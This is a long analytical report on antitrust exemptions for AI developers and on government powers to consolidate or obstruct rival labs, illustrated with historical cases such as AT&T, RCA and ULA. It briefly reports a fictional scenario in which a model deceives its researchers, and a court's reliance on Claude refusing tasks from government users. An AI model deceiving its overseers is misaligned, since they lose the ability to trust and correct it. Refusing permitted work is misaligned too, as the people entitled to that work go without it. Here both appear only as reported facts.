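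An agreement between AI developers may be illegal even if they have a good safety reason for it. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society had barred its members from competing on price for engineering work. It argued that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous construction. The Supreme Court rejected this argument and held that a defendant cannot justify a restraint by claiming that competition itself is harmful. AI developers would be making much the same claim if they said that competition was making them careless.

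The developers could reply that the slowdown was a necessary part of a joint safety programme. Courts accept that some activities need common rules. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court agreed that college sport could not exist without such rules. It therefore weighed the benefits and harms of the colleges' limit on televised football games, but still found the limit illegal.

### The exemption in the defence bill

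Some senators were working on an exemption before Amodei published his first essay. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported on 17 September that they had secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the defence policy bill earlier in the year. The proposal is associated with Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Adam Schiff, a California Democrat. Congress passes a defence bill every year, which makes it a convenient place to put measures that might not get a vote of their own.

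The exemption's effect would depend on the conduct it covers. An exemption for sharing threat information would mostly confirm what officials already say is legal. An exemption for agreements to limit training or release would permit conduct that courts might otherwise condemn outright.

The exemption's future was uncertain in early December. In his second essay, Amodei urged Congress to pass three bills, which Mowshowitz lists as Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. They concern China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, not antitrust law.

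Any bill not passed before the present Congress ends in early January will lapse. Democrats will then control both houses, as Parekh (2026) notes in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*. This change does not clearly make an exemption more or less likely, because the idea has critics in both parties.

### What officials and critics think

Andrew Ferguson, the Republican chairman of the FTC, suspects large developers want protection from competition. "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," he told an audience in Washington in September. Lina Khan, who led the FTC under President Biden, argued that existing laws deal with dangerous or defective products.

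Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's Antitrust Division under Biden, said that legitimate collaboration on safety and security needs no exemption because antitrust law does not prohibit it. He also said that companies "do not need to coordinate" to deliver safe products. Under his view, developers could warn one another about threats without a waiver, but they would not get one for a joint slowdown.

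Associate Attorney General Stanley Woodward, who now heads the Antitrust Division, thinks existing law leaves enough room for cooperation on safety and has offered to meet with any frontier developer that has a concern. Mondaq reports that the department is considering new guidance and that Woodward referred to the 2014 statement. OpenAI also thinks safety talks need no waiver, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, supported Amodei's call to slow down.

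David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised President Trump on AI, opposes any new regulation. In August he wrote that a regulator would be "a DMV for AI", referring to the American offices that issue driving licences and are known for long queues. He expected models to wait for approval while China carried on without such rules, according to Fortune (2026). He made these remarks a month before Amodei raised the waiver, and they concern regulation rather than cooperation between companies.

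Other critics focus on who would gain. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption a ruse. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) points out that Anthropic would be better off if its competitors also had to pay for outside evaluators. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator, an amount few new companies could match.

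These are reasons for suspicion, but they don't prove bad faith. A developer that really feared an accident would also want its competitors to follow the same rules, since an accident at any of them could harm everyone. Lobbying for those rules is lawful, because the Supreme Court held in 1961, in a dispute between railways and truckers, that competitors may campaign together for legislation even if they hope it will hurt a rival.

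The case for a waiver is that AI companies can't be sure they are safe from antitrust suits, because customers and states can sue regardless of what federal officials say. A company's lawyers may therefore advise it not to meet with competitors. Mondaq acknowledges that private plaintiffs might try to punish AI companies for safety measures that regulators would allow.

The agencies added to this uncertainty in December 2024 by withdrawing their guidelines on collaboration between competitors. Khan and Kanter led the two agencies at the time, and Ferguson, then an ordinary commissioner, voted against the withdrawal. Under the guidelines' "safety zone" for joint research, the agencies would not normally challenge a collaboration if at least three other independent research efforts remained in the field.

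In the invented market of seven developers, a research partnership between three of them would have left four outside it and could have qualified for the safety zone. A safety programme that included all seven would have left none outside, so the safety zone would not have covered it, though it could still have been legal. If the replacement guidelines that the agencies began to consider in February 2026 copy the old test, they will help small partnerships more than they help an industry-wide effort.

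### How a waiver for several companies could protect a few

A waiver for several rivals is much more limited than protection for one. If all seven developers agreed to share safety research, they would still compete for customers, and the concentration index would stay at 1,500. Section 2 of the Sherman Act would still apply to the leader if it tried to shut out the others by itself. The government could also end the waiver and immediately have seven competitors, which it could not do after a merger.

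A waiver could still end up protecting its members from outside competitors. Suppose only the five largest developers join, they hold 80% of the compute between them, and they decide who else may join. They share warnings and test results with one another, and the government buys only models that have passed their tests. Two companies left outside have to find the same weaknesses at their own expense, and they lose government contracts while they wait for admission. Published entry conditions, with appeals to a regulator or court, would reduce this danger, as would a rule that members must share warnings about threats with outsiders.

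Control over training and release would be even more dangerous. A limit on compute could favour the leader or its smaller rivals, depending on how the members set it. Suppose the leader has 20 units of compute and the smallest developer has 10. A common ceiling of 20 units would hold back the leader and let the smallest developer catch up. If every member could instead expand by 50% a year, after one year the leader would have 30 units and the smallest developer 15. The gap would grow from 10 units to 15, and the smallest developer would have given up its chance to expand faster. If members had to approve one another's release dates, they could also delay a rival that was about to overtake them.

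American carmakers faced an accusation of this kind in 1969, when the Justice Department sued them. They had agreed in 1955 to share their patents on devices that reduce pollution from cars, without charging one another royalties. The department alleged that they had used this arrangement to delay the devices, partly by agreeing on when to install them. The companies settled without admitting wrongdoing, so no court decided whether the allegation was true. But the case shows how cooperation on safety could leave the public less safe, because each company has less reason to hurry if it doesn't expect a competitor to install a better device first. A waiver for AI could avoid this by letting developers share safety methods while a public authority, rather than the developers, decided when a model was too dangerous to release.

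A waiver's duration also matters. Agreements under section 708 of the Defense Production Act last at most five years, after which companies must show again that they need them. If a waiver has no end date, its opponents must instead persuade Congress to act against an industry that has come to depend on it. For example, the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945 gave insurers a broad antitrust exemption for business that the states regulate. Congress did not remove most of that protection from health insurers until January 2021, and other insurers still have it.

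## How can a government absorb or stop the rivals?

An antitrust exemption allows rival developers to merge, but they may not want to. A government that wants a single project then has to persuade them, buy them out or make it hard for them to continue. American officials have far more ways to obstruct a developer than to take one over. They can cut a company off from government customers, and perhaps from chips and foreign staff, but they have almost no power to transfer a working company to a competitor against its owners' will.

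### Mergers, contracts and shares

The President needs no legal authority to invite the chief executives to the White House and urge them to combine. Persuasion works best when one of the companies is desperate. In March 2008 the investment bank Bear Stearns was about to run out of money, and the Federal Reserve helped JPMorgan Chase buy it by lending $29 billion against some of Bear's riskier assets. A well-financed AI developer can refuse. Even if its chief executive is willing, the directors have duties to the shareholders, who usually vote on a merger. Google could hardly give up its AI laboratory without keeping a copy of the models, because its search engine and cloud business use them.

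Officials can make refusal less attractive by giving the leader all the government's business. The Competition in Contracting Act of 1984 generally requires agencies to let companies compete for contracts, but it allows exceptions, such as keeping a supplier available in case of a national emergency. The Defense Department can also use an "other transaction" agreement, a flexible contract for research and prototypes that is exempt from many of the usual purchasing rules. But an exclusive contract hurts only rivals that depend on the government, and the leading developers have many private customers. The Pentagon has also tended to divide its business among several companies. Chatham House notes that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had each signed deals with it by 2025.

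A government can also become a part-owner. In August 2025 Intel, the struggling chip maker, agreed to sell the US government 433 million shares, about 10% of the company, for $8.9 billion. Intel had expected to receive this money as grants and awards: $5.7 billion under the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 and $3.2 billion from a programme to make secure chips for the military. The government gained little control, because it took no seat on the board and agreed to vote with the board on most matters.

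The terms of a stake can matter more than its size. Two months before the Intel deal, the government obtained a single "golden share" in U.S. Steel, which lets the President veto decisions such as moving production abroad. It could demand this because Nippon Steel of Japan needed national security approval to buy the company. In China, a state-backed investor bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary in 2021 and got one of its three board seats.

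Senior officials in the Trump administration have also reportedly discussed taking stakes in major AI companies (Transformer, *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, June 2026). Sam Altman had suggested that OpenAI could voluntarily give the government shares. If the government owned 10% of every frontier developer, it would profit whichever one won and would have no financial reason to favour the leader. A stake in the leader alone would give it such a reason, but the rivals would still be in business.

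### Orders under the Defense Production Act

Title I of the Defense Production Act lets the President require companies to fill orders for national defence before all others. Contractors pass this priority on to their suppliers. If the leader had a defence contract with a top priority rating, it could place rated orders for the chips and computing time that contract required. A cloud company with 100,000 chips to rent might then have to set aside 60,000 for the leader and leave 40,000 for everyone else. The leader could not lawfully use the rating to get chips or computing time for serving its ordinary customers.

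The same title lets the President allocate materials, services and facilities. Under its regulations, the Commerce Department can issue "directives" ordering a company to stop making something or to use its facilities for a different purpose. This is probably the closest thing in American law to an order closing a rival's AI project. Presidents have seldom used the allocation power, though the government used it in April 2020 to keep respirators and medical gloves in the country during the pandemic. Before controlling the general civilian market for a material, the President must find that it is scarce and essential to national defence, and that defence needs cannot otherwise be met without seriously disrupting civilian supply.

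An executive who deliberately disobeys an order under this title risks a fine of up to $10,000 and a year in prison. A company that obeys is protected if doing so forces it to break another contract. But suppliers can turn down a rated order for something they do not sell, or from a buyer who will not accept their regular terms. The Act also no longer lets the government take property, because Congress let that power expire in 1953.

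The priority and allocation powers were due to expire on 30 September 2026, and it is uncertain whether they are still in force. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reports that the administration was still steering money under the Act to energy projects in late October. That suggests the powers were renewed but doesn't prove it, since agencies can still carry out contracts they signed before a lapse.

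The Defense Production Act has been renewed at least 53 times since 1950 and has lapsed at least twice in the past 40 years, most recently in October and November 2025, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. During a lapse, agencies can't issue new rated contracts or add ratings to unrated ones, but they can arguably place rated orders under certain existing rated contracts, according to Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*. The Congressional Research Service lists the review of foreign investments, which gave the government its leverage over U.S. Steel, as one of the Act's permanent parts.

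### A scenario in which the leader gets its rivals' compute

The best-known fictional use of these powers is in *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published in April 2025. In the scenario, the leading American AI developer is OpenBrain and the main Chinese one is DeepCent. In the darker of its two endings, OpenBrain keeps racing and AI eventually kills almost everyone.

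The consolidation happens in the other ending, "slowdown". OpenBrain shuts down its best model after researchers discover that it has been deceiving them, and replaces it with a safer but less capable one. By November 2027 DeepCent is catching up. The President uses the Defense Production Act to effectively shut down the AGI projects of the five leading American rivals and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain.

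In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's share of the world's AI compute rises from 20% to 50%. Since the United States has about 70% of the world total, OpenBrain's share of American compute rises from roughly 29% to 71%. The rest of the American compute sits in small clusters, runs critical applications or would be too hard to secure. The scenario puts China's share of world compute at 10% a few months earlier, so OpenBrain ends up with about five times China's compute.

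*AI 2027* says its slowdown ending is not a recommendation and is meant to show how humans might most plausibly stay in control from the same starting point. The legal steps in it are easier than they would be in practice because the rivals' leaders accept nominal payments for their compute, join OpenBrain's new management with much of their staff, and do not sue.

| Step in the scenario | Real power that might permit it | Main obstacle |
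|---|---|---|
| OpenBrain gets a government contract with a top-priority rating | An "other transaction" agreement, with a rating under the Defense Production Act | The rating power may have lapsed |
| Five rivals stop their AGI projects | An allocation directive | Courts might not accept such a broad use of a power over supplies |
| The rivals sell most of their compute to OpenBrain | A voluntary sale, or rated orders for computing time | The Act cannot force a sale of the data centres, and a voluntary sale needs antitrust clearance |
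| The rivals' leaders and staff join OpenBrain | Their own consent | They can refuse |

The token payments are probably the least realistic part. Shareholders could sue directors who sold billions of dollars' worth of chips for next to nothing. Some companies also borrow against their chips, and their lenders would want to be repaid before OpenBrain took delivery. The government could avoid these disputes by paying the market price, but it would need an appropriation from Congress.

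### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic. The department had begun using Anthropic's model, Claude, in March 2025 under a usage policy written for government customers, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the department that July, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*. In September 2025 the department insisted that Claude be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

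The department set a deadline of 27 February 2026. ExoBrain (2026) reported that if Anthropic did not agree to unrestricted military use by then, the department might designate it a "supply chain risk" and compel it under the Defense Production Act. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is too risky to use and the second that it is essential. A priority order under the Act would also have raised a new legal question, because Anthropic could have argued that its usage policy was part of its regular terms of sale, or that a model retrained without restrictions was a product it did not sell.

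The Defense Department chose to designate Anthropic under two procurement laws, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth notified the company on 4 March. The designations stopped defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the department. Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court.

- On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in a federal court in California, ruled for Anthropic on the designation under a defence procurement law, 10 U.S.C. 3252. She found that it was invalid under the statute and that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against the company for speaking out, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). She blocked it permanently.
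- On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 by two votes to one.

Anthropic asked the Washington court on 13 October to rehear the case. On 18 November the administration urged the court to refuse, as Foretek reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026).

The majority in Washington relied on evidence that Claude had refused tasks from government users. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department could reasonably fear that a defence system built on Claude might fail when needed, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. He also rejected the retaliation claim, reasoning that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the department considered essential. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson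 dissented. She thought Congress had passed the 2018 law to stop threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, and that an American company openly building in safety restrictions did not resemble them.

National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) explains that the ruling makes the power easier to use against domestic companies, because the government does not have to show hostile intent. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) objects that contractors are now less sure what counts as a risk. A developer that insisted on its own terms of use would be exposed to this power. But officials could not use it against a company merely for competing with the favoured developer, because they would still have to identify a danger to government systems.

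Nobody has shown that the Pentagon was trying to create a national champion. The dispute concerned two uses of Claude, and the department already had agreements with several of Anthropic's competitors. But the case does show that procurement powers reach far beyond the government's own purchases. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. If so, it has lost at least ten times the value of the $200 million contract. The designation hurt Anthropic but did not stop it, as the company kept its private customers and released new frontier models that June.

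### Eighteen days without Claude Fable 5

Those new models also brought Anthropic into conflict with the Commerce Department, which sent it an "is-informed" letter on 12 June 2026. Such a letter notifies a company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic now needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to its Fable and Mythos models. The rule applied worldwide and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States.

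Another American company had reportedly warned officials that researchers could bypass the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and use the models to find and exploit unknown software flaws. Anthropic considered the problem minor. It said it could not exclude only foreigners at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

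The letter cited two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the Commerce Department require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

Mayer Brown lists several ways the letter went beyond earlier practice. Commerce had never treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. It had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that giving customers remote access to software was not an export. A bill then before Congress would have given Commerce power over remote access, which implies that it may not have had that power already. The letter also covered foreigners from every country, although the intelligence rule names particular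 ones.

An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. On 26 June Commerce exempted some trusted partners and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that on 30 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence for either family of models. The restriction had lasted 18 days. The lawsuit was still pending, and no court had ruled that Commerce had to end the restriction.

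Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) reports that some people suspected the government was singling out Anthropic because of the earlier quarrel. They had no proof, and there is some evidence that officials were not helping a favoured competitor, since another developer said on 26 June that it was limiting its own new models to a small group of partners at the government's request.

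Even so, the episode shows how quickly the government can act against a developer. A single letter, which Commerce did not publish, took two leading models off the market on the day Anthropic received it. The restriction also applied to foreign employees, so a longer one could have disrupted research as well as sales. Commerce had just done this with an export law, so Live in the Future understates the government's leverage when it argues that, without a statute for controlling model releases, that leverage depends entirely on companies' willingness to comply.

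Export controls are less useful for closing a rival permanently. The letter did not forbid Anthropic from serving American citizens, so the company could have kept its domestic customers if it had been able to check users' nationality reliably. A longer restriction would have given Anthropic time to build those checks and a judge time to decide whether the letter was legal.

### Buying a developer that won't sell

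The American constitution allows the government to take private property for public use if it pays just compensation, which usually means the market price. This property includes trade secrets, as the Supreme Court recognised in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about data that a pesticide maker had given to regulators. A developer's unpublished methods and model weights would probably qualify. But the constitution does not give the President a general power to take a company on his own authority.

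In April 1952, with steelworkers about to strike during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills. The companies sued, and that June the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* that he had no authority to do so without Congress. The Defense Production Act still allowed the government to requisition property at the time, but the government had called the procedure too cumbersome for the emergency.

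A few narrower seizure laws remain. Section 18 of the Selective Service Act of 1948 lets the President order goods that Congress has authorised exclusively for the armed forces. If the manufacturer refuses, the government can take possession of the plant and pay fair compensation. It is debatable whether an AI model counts as such goods and a data centre as such a plant. Even if both did, the law is about filling military orders, so it would be a poor basis for giving the plant to a competitor. The government can also use a patented invention without the owner's permission, leaving the owner to sue for payment, but many of a developer's most valuable methods are trade secrets rather than patents.

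The government would almost certainly need a new act of Congress to force the sale of a whole developer. If the six smaller companies in the invented market of seven were worth $200 billion each, the government would owe their shareholders $1.2 trillion to buy them all. It could reduce the bill by buying only their compute, but the companies would keep their staff and models and could rent chips elsewhere.

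Secrecy orders would cost the government less but would also do less to stop rivals. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office can forbid an inventor to disclose an invention if publishing the patent would harm national security, but an AI developer can avoid the Act by not applying for a patent. The government can classify work that a company does for it under contract, but it generally can't classify research that a company funds and conducts on its own.

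Nuclear weapons are the exception, because the Atomic Energy Act treats information about their design as secret even if a private citizen works it out alone. In March 1979 the government used this law to get a court order stopping the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. It dropped the case in September after other publications had printed similar information. Congress could pass a comparable law for AI, or require a licence to train the most capable models and issue only one. A secrecy law alone would stop rivals from publishing, which many of them already avoid, but they could keep training models.

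### Can a government take over people and know-how?

A critic of forced consolidation can object that the government could seize a developer's buildings, chips and model weights, but not its staff. A model loses value within months as better ones appear, and the people who know how to build its successor can resign. California, where many of them work, does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor.

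AI researchers do change employers. Noam Shazeer, who helped write the 2017 paper behind today's language models, left Google in 2021 to co-found Character.AI. Google got him back in 2024 through a $2.7 billion licensing deal. In June 2026 he announced that he was leaving again, this time for OpenAI, according to Live in the Future. Employees can also act together. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he was back within five days. In the *AI 2027* scenario, the White House considers replacing OpenBrain's chief executive in October 2027, before the consolidation, but gives up the idea after intense protests by the staff.

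The objection that researchers would resign is persuasive against a hostile takeover but much weaker against a plan to stop the rivals, because a researcher who resigns still needs an enormous amount of compute to build a competing model. If the favoured developer has 71% of the country's compute and priority orders for new chips, there may be nowhere else in America to do frontier work. Some researchers would then join the project reluctantly, and others would retire, teach or go abroad. The government would lose some of the researchers it had hoped to acquire, but it would still have removed the competition.

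The government could also make it harder to take know-how to an adversary. In October 2022 the Commerce Department barred Americans without a licence from helping certain Chinese factories make advanced chips. Within days the Dutch equipment maker ASML told its American staff to stop serving customers in China. A similar rule could cover work on frontier AI models, but it would do little about foreign researchers who went home after the government closed their employer.

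A government is therefore likely to achieve more through pay and persuasion than through seizure. A favoured developer with government backing could make its rivals' best teams the kind of offer Nvidia made to Groq's, and a rival that lost enough people might agree to merge.

### Open and foreign models

None of these tools can recall a model after its developer has published the weights. Anyone who has downloaded them can keep running and adapting the model. American export controls generally do not cover freely available technology and software, so an order like the one that suspended Fable 5 would be hard to apply to published weights. The threat of closure could lead to more open models, because a developer that expected to lose its business might publish its weights first.

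Foreign developers are mostly outside the President's reach, although he can make it harder for them to sell in America. In June 2024 the Commerce Department used its rules on technology from foreign adversaries to ban the Russian company Kaspersky from selling its antivirus software to Americans. It could probably do the same to a Chinese company that sells access to its models over the internet. But Chinese open models are already widely used in America, and a ban on them would have to cover copies that companies run on their own computers, with no foreign supplier to receive an order.

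Developers in allied countries present a different problem, because their governments may want to keep them. Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, has its headquarters in London. Under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, British ministers can review, attach conditions to or block a change in the control of a company in Britain. If Google agreed to put DeepMind into a joint venture arranged by the White House, the British government could still block the transfer.

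## What happened when the United States protected one company?

American officials have protected single companies before, in technologies they thought too important to leave to ordinary competition. AT&T ran most of the telephone network for decades, the Navy helped create the Radio Corporation of America (RCA), and for more than eight years one company launched nearly all large military satellites. In the 1990s the Pentagon also encouraged its weapons suppliers to merge, but a handful of companies remained.

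### AT&T and the telephone network

In the early 1900s, AT&T, the parent company of the Bell System, competed with thousands of independent telephone companies. Many towns had two networks that did not connect, so a shop that wanted to reach every customer needed two telephones. AT&T's president, Theodore Vail, argued that one regulated company should run a single system that reached everyone.

The government was slow to accept this aim. In December 1913, with AT&T facing an antitrust suit, its vice-president Nathan Kingsbury promised the Attorney General that the company would sell its shares in the telegraph company Western Union, connect independents to its long-distance lines and stop buying competing telephone companies. These promises became known as the Kingsbury Commitment.

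The third promise soon weakened, according to Broadband Breakfast's *The Kingsbury Commitment Promised Competition. AT&T Got 98% of Long Distance*. In 1914 the Attorney General's office let Bell buy an independent network in a town with competing systems. From 1917 Bell could buy an independent network if it sold the same number of telephone connections to independents elsewhere. If Bell bought 5,000 connections in one town and sold 5,000 in another, the independents would together have as many connections as before, but customers in both towns might have only one company to choose from.

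According to History of Computer Communications, many independents wanted to sell to Bell by 1921, partly because Bell had already bought so many others that those left had little hope of building a rival national network. That June the U.S. Congress (1921) passed the Willis-Graham Act. Telephone companies that wanted to merge now applied to the Interstate Commerce Commission, which mainly regulated railways. The commission notified the governors and regulators of the states concerned and held a public hearing. If it found that the merger would benefit customers and the public, it issued a certificate, which exempted the merger from any act of Congress that would make it unlawful. The states kept their own powers over telephone companies.

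The commission approved 271 of the 274 requests it received between 1921 and 1934. The exemption outlasted the commission's role and the Bell System. Congress repealed it on 8 February 1996, according to the United States Code's *Consolidations and mergers of telephone companies*.

By 1956 AT&T controlled 98% of the country's long-distance telephone facilities and 85% of its local ones. It bought its equipment from its own subsidiary, Western Electric, which made more than 90% of American telecommunications equipment. These figures come from *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017), a study of the Bell System's patents.

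AT&T's research laboratory, Bell Labs, is the best evidence that a protected monopoly can be inventive. It employed 6,000 people in 1950, a third of them scientists and engineers. Its researchers invented the transistor and the solar cell, and one of them, Claude Shannon, founded information theory. Regulators let AT&T earn a set return on its investment, so it could pay for research that might take decades to produce anything useful. But in 1934 federal investigators found that the company was using only 4,225 of the 9,255 patents it owned or controlled.

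### How the Pentagon kept AT&T together in 1956

The Justice Department sued AT&T in January 1949. It accused the company of shutting other manufacturers out of the telephone equipment market by using exclusive contracts and refusing to license its patents. The department wanted Western Electric separated from AT&T and split into three competing companies, and it wanted AT&T to buy its equipment through competitive bidding.

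The Defense Department took AT&T's side. Bell Labs had helped develop radar during the Second World War, and the Bell System ran Sandia, one of the main nuclear weapons laboratories. With the department's support, AT&T got the case frozen in early 1952 by arguing that the Korean War effort needed the company. Defense Secretary Charles Wilson later told the Attorney General that separating Western Electric from Bell would be "contrary to the vital interests of our nation".

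The government and AT&T settled in January 1956 with a consent decree that left the company intact. AT&T agreed to stay out of every business except telecommunications and to license its existing patents without charging royalties. These 7,820 patents made up 1.3% of all American patents then in force. A House subcommittee investigated the settlement and in 1959 called it "devoid of merit", because AT&T still owned Western Electric and bought its equipment there.

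### What happened when Bell opened its patents

The decree created an unusually good natural experiment because it changed only access to Bell's patents. Normally, when a government makes a monopolist share its technology, it also breaks up the company, and nobody can tell which measure had the effect. More than half of the patents also had their main uses outside telecommunications, in industries where Bell did not sell anything.

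Watzinger and colleagues measured later inventions by counting how often other companies' new patents cited Bell's old ones. They used only Bell patents published before 1949, because Bell might have changed its behaviour after the Justice Department sued. They matched each one with other companies' patents from the same year and technical field that had received the same number of citations up to 1949. They found matches for 4,533 Bell patents among 70,180 others.

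From 1949 to 1954 the two groups received almost the same number of new citations. From 1955, when companies could already have known that free licences were coming, Bell's patents received more. Without the decree, each Bell patent would have received an estimated 0.115 citations a year from other companies between 1955 and 1960. The decree added an estimated 0.020, an increase of 17%.

Most of the gain came from newcomers. Citations from start-ups and individual inventors rose by 32%, while those from large, established companies rose by about 6%. Gordon Moore, who co-founded Intel, credited the 1949 suit with allowing the independent semiconductor industry "to really get started".

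General Electric, Westinghouse, RCA and International Telephone and Telegraph gained nothing from the decree because they already had patent agreements with Bell. These four companies did not cite Bell's patents more often after 1955, so a general surge of interest in Bell's fields is unlikely to explain why other companies did.

The study found no increase in innovation in telephone equipment, the industry that the Justice Department had sued over. A start-up could now use Bell's designs for free, but Bell's operating companies would connect only telephones made by Western Electric. In the published version of the paper, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020) likewise report a lasting rise in innovation, but only outside telecommunications.

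Citations are a rough measure of invention, and patent examiners add some of them. The estimate that the extra patents were worth $5.7 billion is an upper limit, because it assumes that nobody could have made the new inventions without Bell's. The study provides good evidence that opening a monopolist's technology helps newcomers who can reach customers on their own. But it takes the existence of Bell Labs as given, so it can't show whether a competitive telephone industry would have invented the transistor.

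### The break-up

The Justice Department sued AT&T again in 1974, and the Defense Department again objected. In 1981 Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger urged the Justice Department to drop the case, arguing that the armed forces relied on a single, centrally managed network. This time the head of the Antitrust Division, William Baxter, refused. Under a settlement announced in January 1982, AT&T gave up its local telephone companies at the start of 1984 and kept Bell Labs, Western Electric and the long-distance business.

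The settlement addressed the military's concern by requiring the newly independent local companies to maintain a single point of contact for national security and emergencies. The Pentagon had said for three decades that a unified company was a military necessity, but this duty to coordinate proved an acceptable substitute.

Watzinger and Schnitzer (2022) found in *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* that telecommunications patenting by American inventors rose by 19% after the break-up. Companies unrelated to Bell accounted for the increase. Bell's successors took out fewer patents than before but produced as many top inventions. On this evidence, the country could have both competition and Bell's best research.

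### RCA and the fear of foreign radio

At the end of the First World War, the main American company in overseas radio was a subsidiary of the British company Marconi. In spring 1919 Marconi wanted to buy powerful long-distance transmitters from General Electric. Britain already dominated the undersea telegraph cables, and American naval officers feared that it would control radio as well. Two of them, Rear Admiral William Bullard and Commander Stanford Hooper, asked General Electric not to sell.

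Navy Secretary Josephus Daniels preferred government ownership, but Congress was unwilling. General Electric instead founded RCA in October 1919, which took over Marconi's American business. RCA's rules limited foreigners to 20% of the shares and allowed a government representative, at first Bullard, to attend board meetings.

RCA's main protection came from patents. After a 1916 court ruling, no company could lawfully make the best radio valves without a competitor's permission, because Marconi held one essential patent and AT&T had acquired the rights to another. In January 1920 the Navy urged General Electric and AT&T to settle their patent disputes. Over the next two years the two companies made agreements with RCA, Westinghouse and the United Fruit Company, which used radio to direct its banana ships. The five companies shared their radio patents and divided the business among themselves,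 though Congress had not exempted them from antitrust law.

The Navy got what it wanted, since an American company now ran the country's main overseas radio service. The patent agreements also removed a real obstacle to making good valves. But in November 1920 Westinghouse began regular broadcasts from a station in Pittsburgh, and within a few years selling radios to households brought in far more money than sending messages abroad. RCA and its partners owned the patents that a good household radio needed. From 1927 RCA licensed other manufacturers for a royalty of 7.5% of the selling price and required them to buy the valves for their new sets from RCA. In 1928 a federal appeals court upheld an order against the valve requirement.

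So a company that the Navy had backed to keep foreigners out of long-distance messaging ended up collecting money from American radio makers, in a market that barely existed when the Navy acted. This could happen without anyone intending it, because the officers had wanted the patents in one place and those patents turned out to be useful in the new market.

The Justice Department sued RCA and its partners in May 1930. The Navy had helped found RCA, but this gave the company no legal immunity. Government involvement didn't protect the oil companies in *Socony-Vacuum* a decade later either. RCA and its partners settled by consent decree in November 1932, shortly before trial. General Electric and Westinghouse agreed to give up their RCA shares and became its competitors. RCA kept a strong position in patents, and in 1958 a second consent decree required it to license many of them.

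### United Launch Alliance

The armed forces need to be able to launch satellites even if one type of rocket has a fault, so the Air Force paid for two, Lockheed Martin's Atlas V and Boeing's Delta IV, which both first flew in 2002. Both companies had expected most of their launch revenue to come from commercial satellites, but that market collapsed and left the government as almost the only customer. In 2005 they proposed to combine their launch businesses in a joint venture, United Launch Alliance (ULA), which would keep both rockets.

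The proposal would create a monopoly in launching medium and heavy government satellites. The Defense Department supported it anyway, telling the FTC that the benefits to national security outweighed the loss of competition. The FTC cleared the venture in October 2006 with a consent order that required ULA to treat all satellite makers equally and keep their confidential information from its two owners, which also make satellites.

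SpaceX, then a three-year-old start-up, had already sued in October 2005 to stop the venture. A federal judge dismissed the suit because SpaceX did not yet have a rocket that could compete. That rule is hard on newcomers, which must build a product before they can complain that the market is closed.

ULA began work in December 2006. The Air Force paid it for each rocket, plus close to $1 billion a year to keep its launch sites and engineers ready whether or not anything flew. In return, the government got reliable launches. By October 2015, ULA had completed 100 without losing a satellite.

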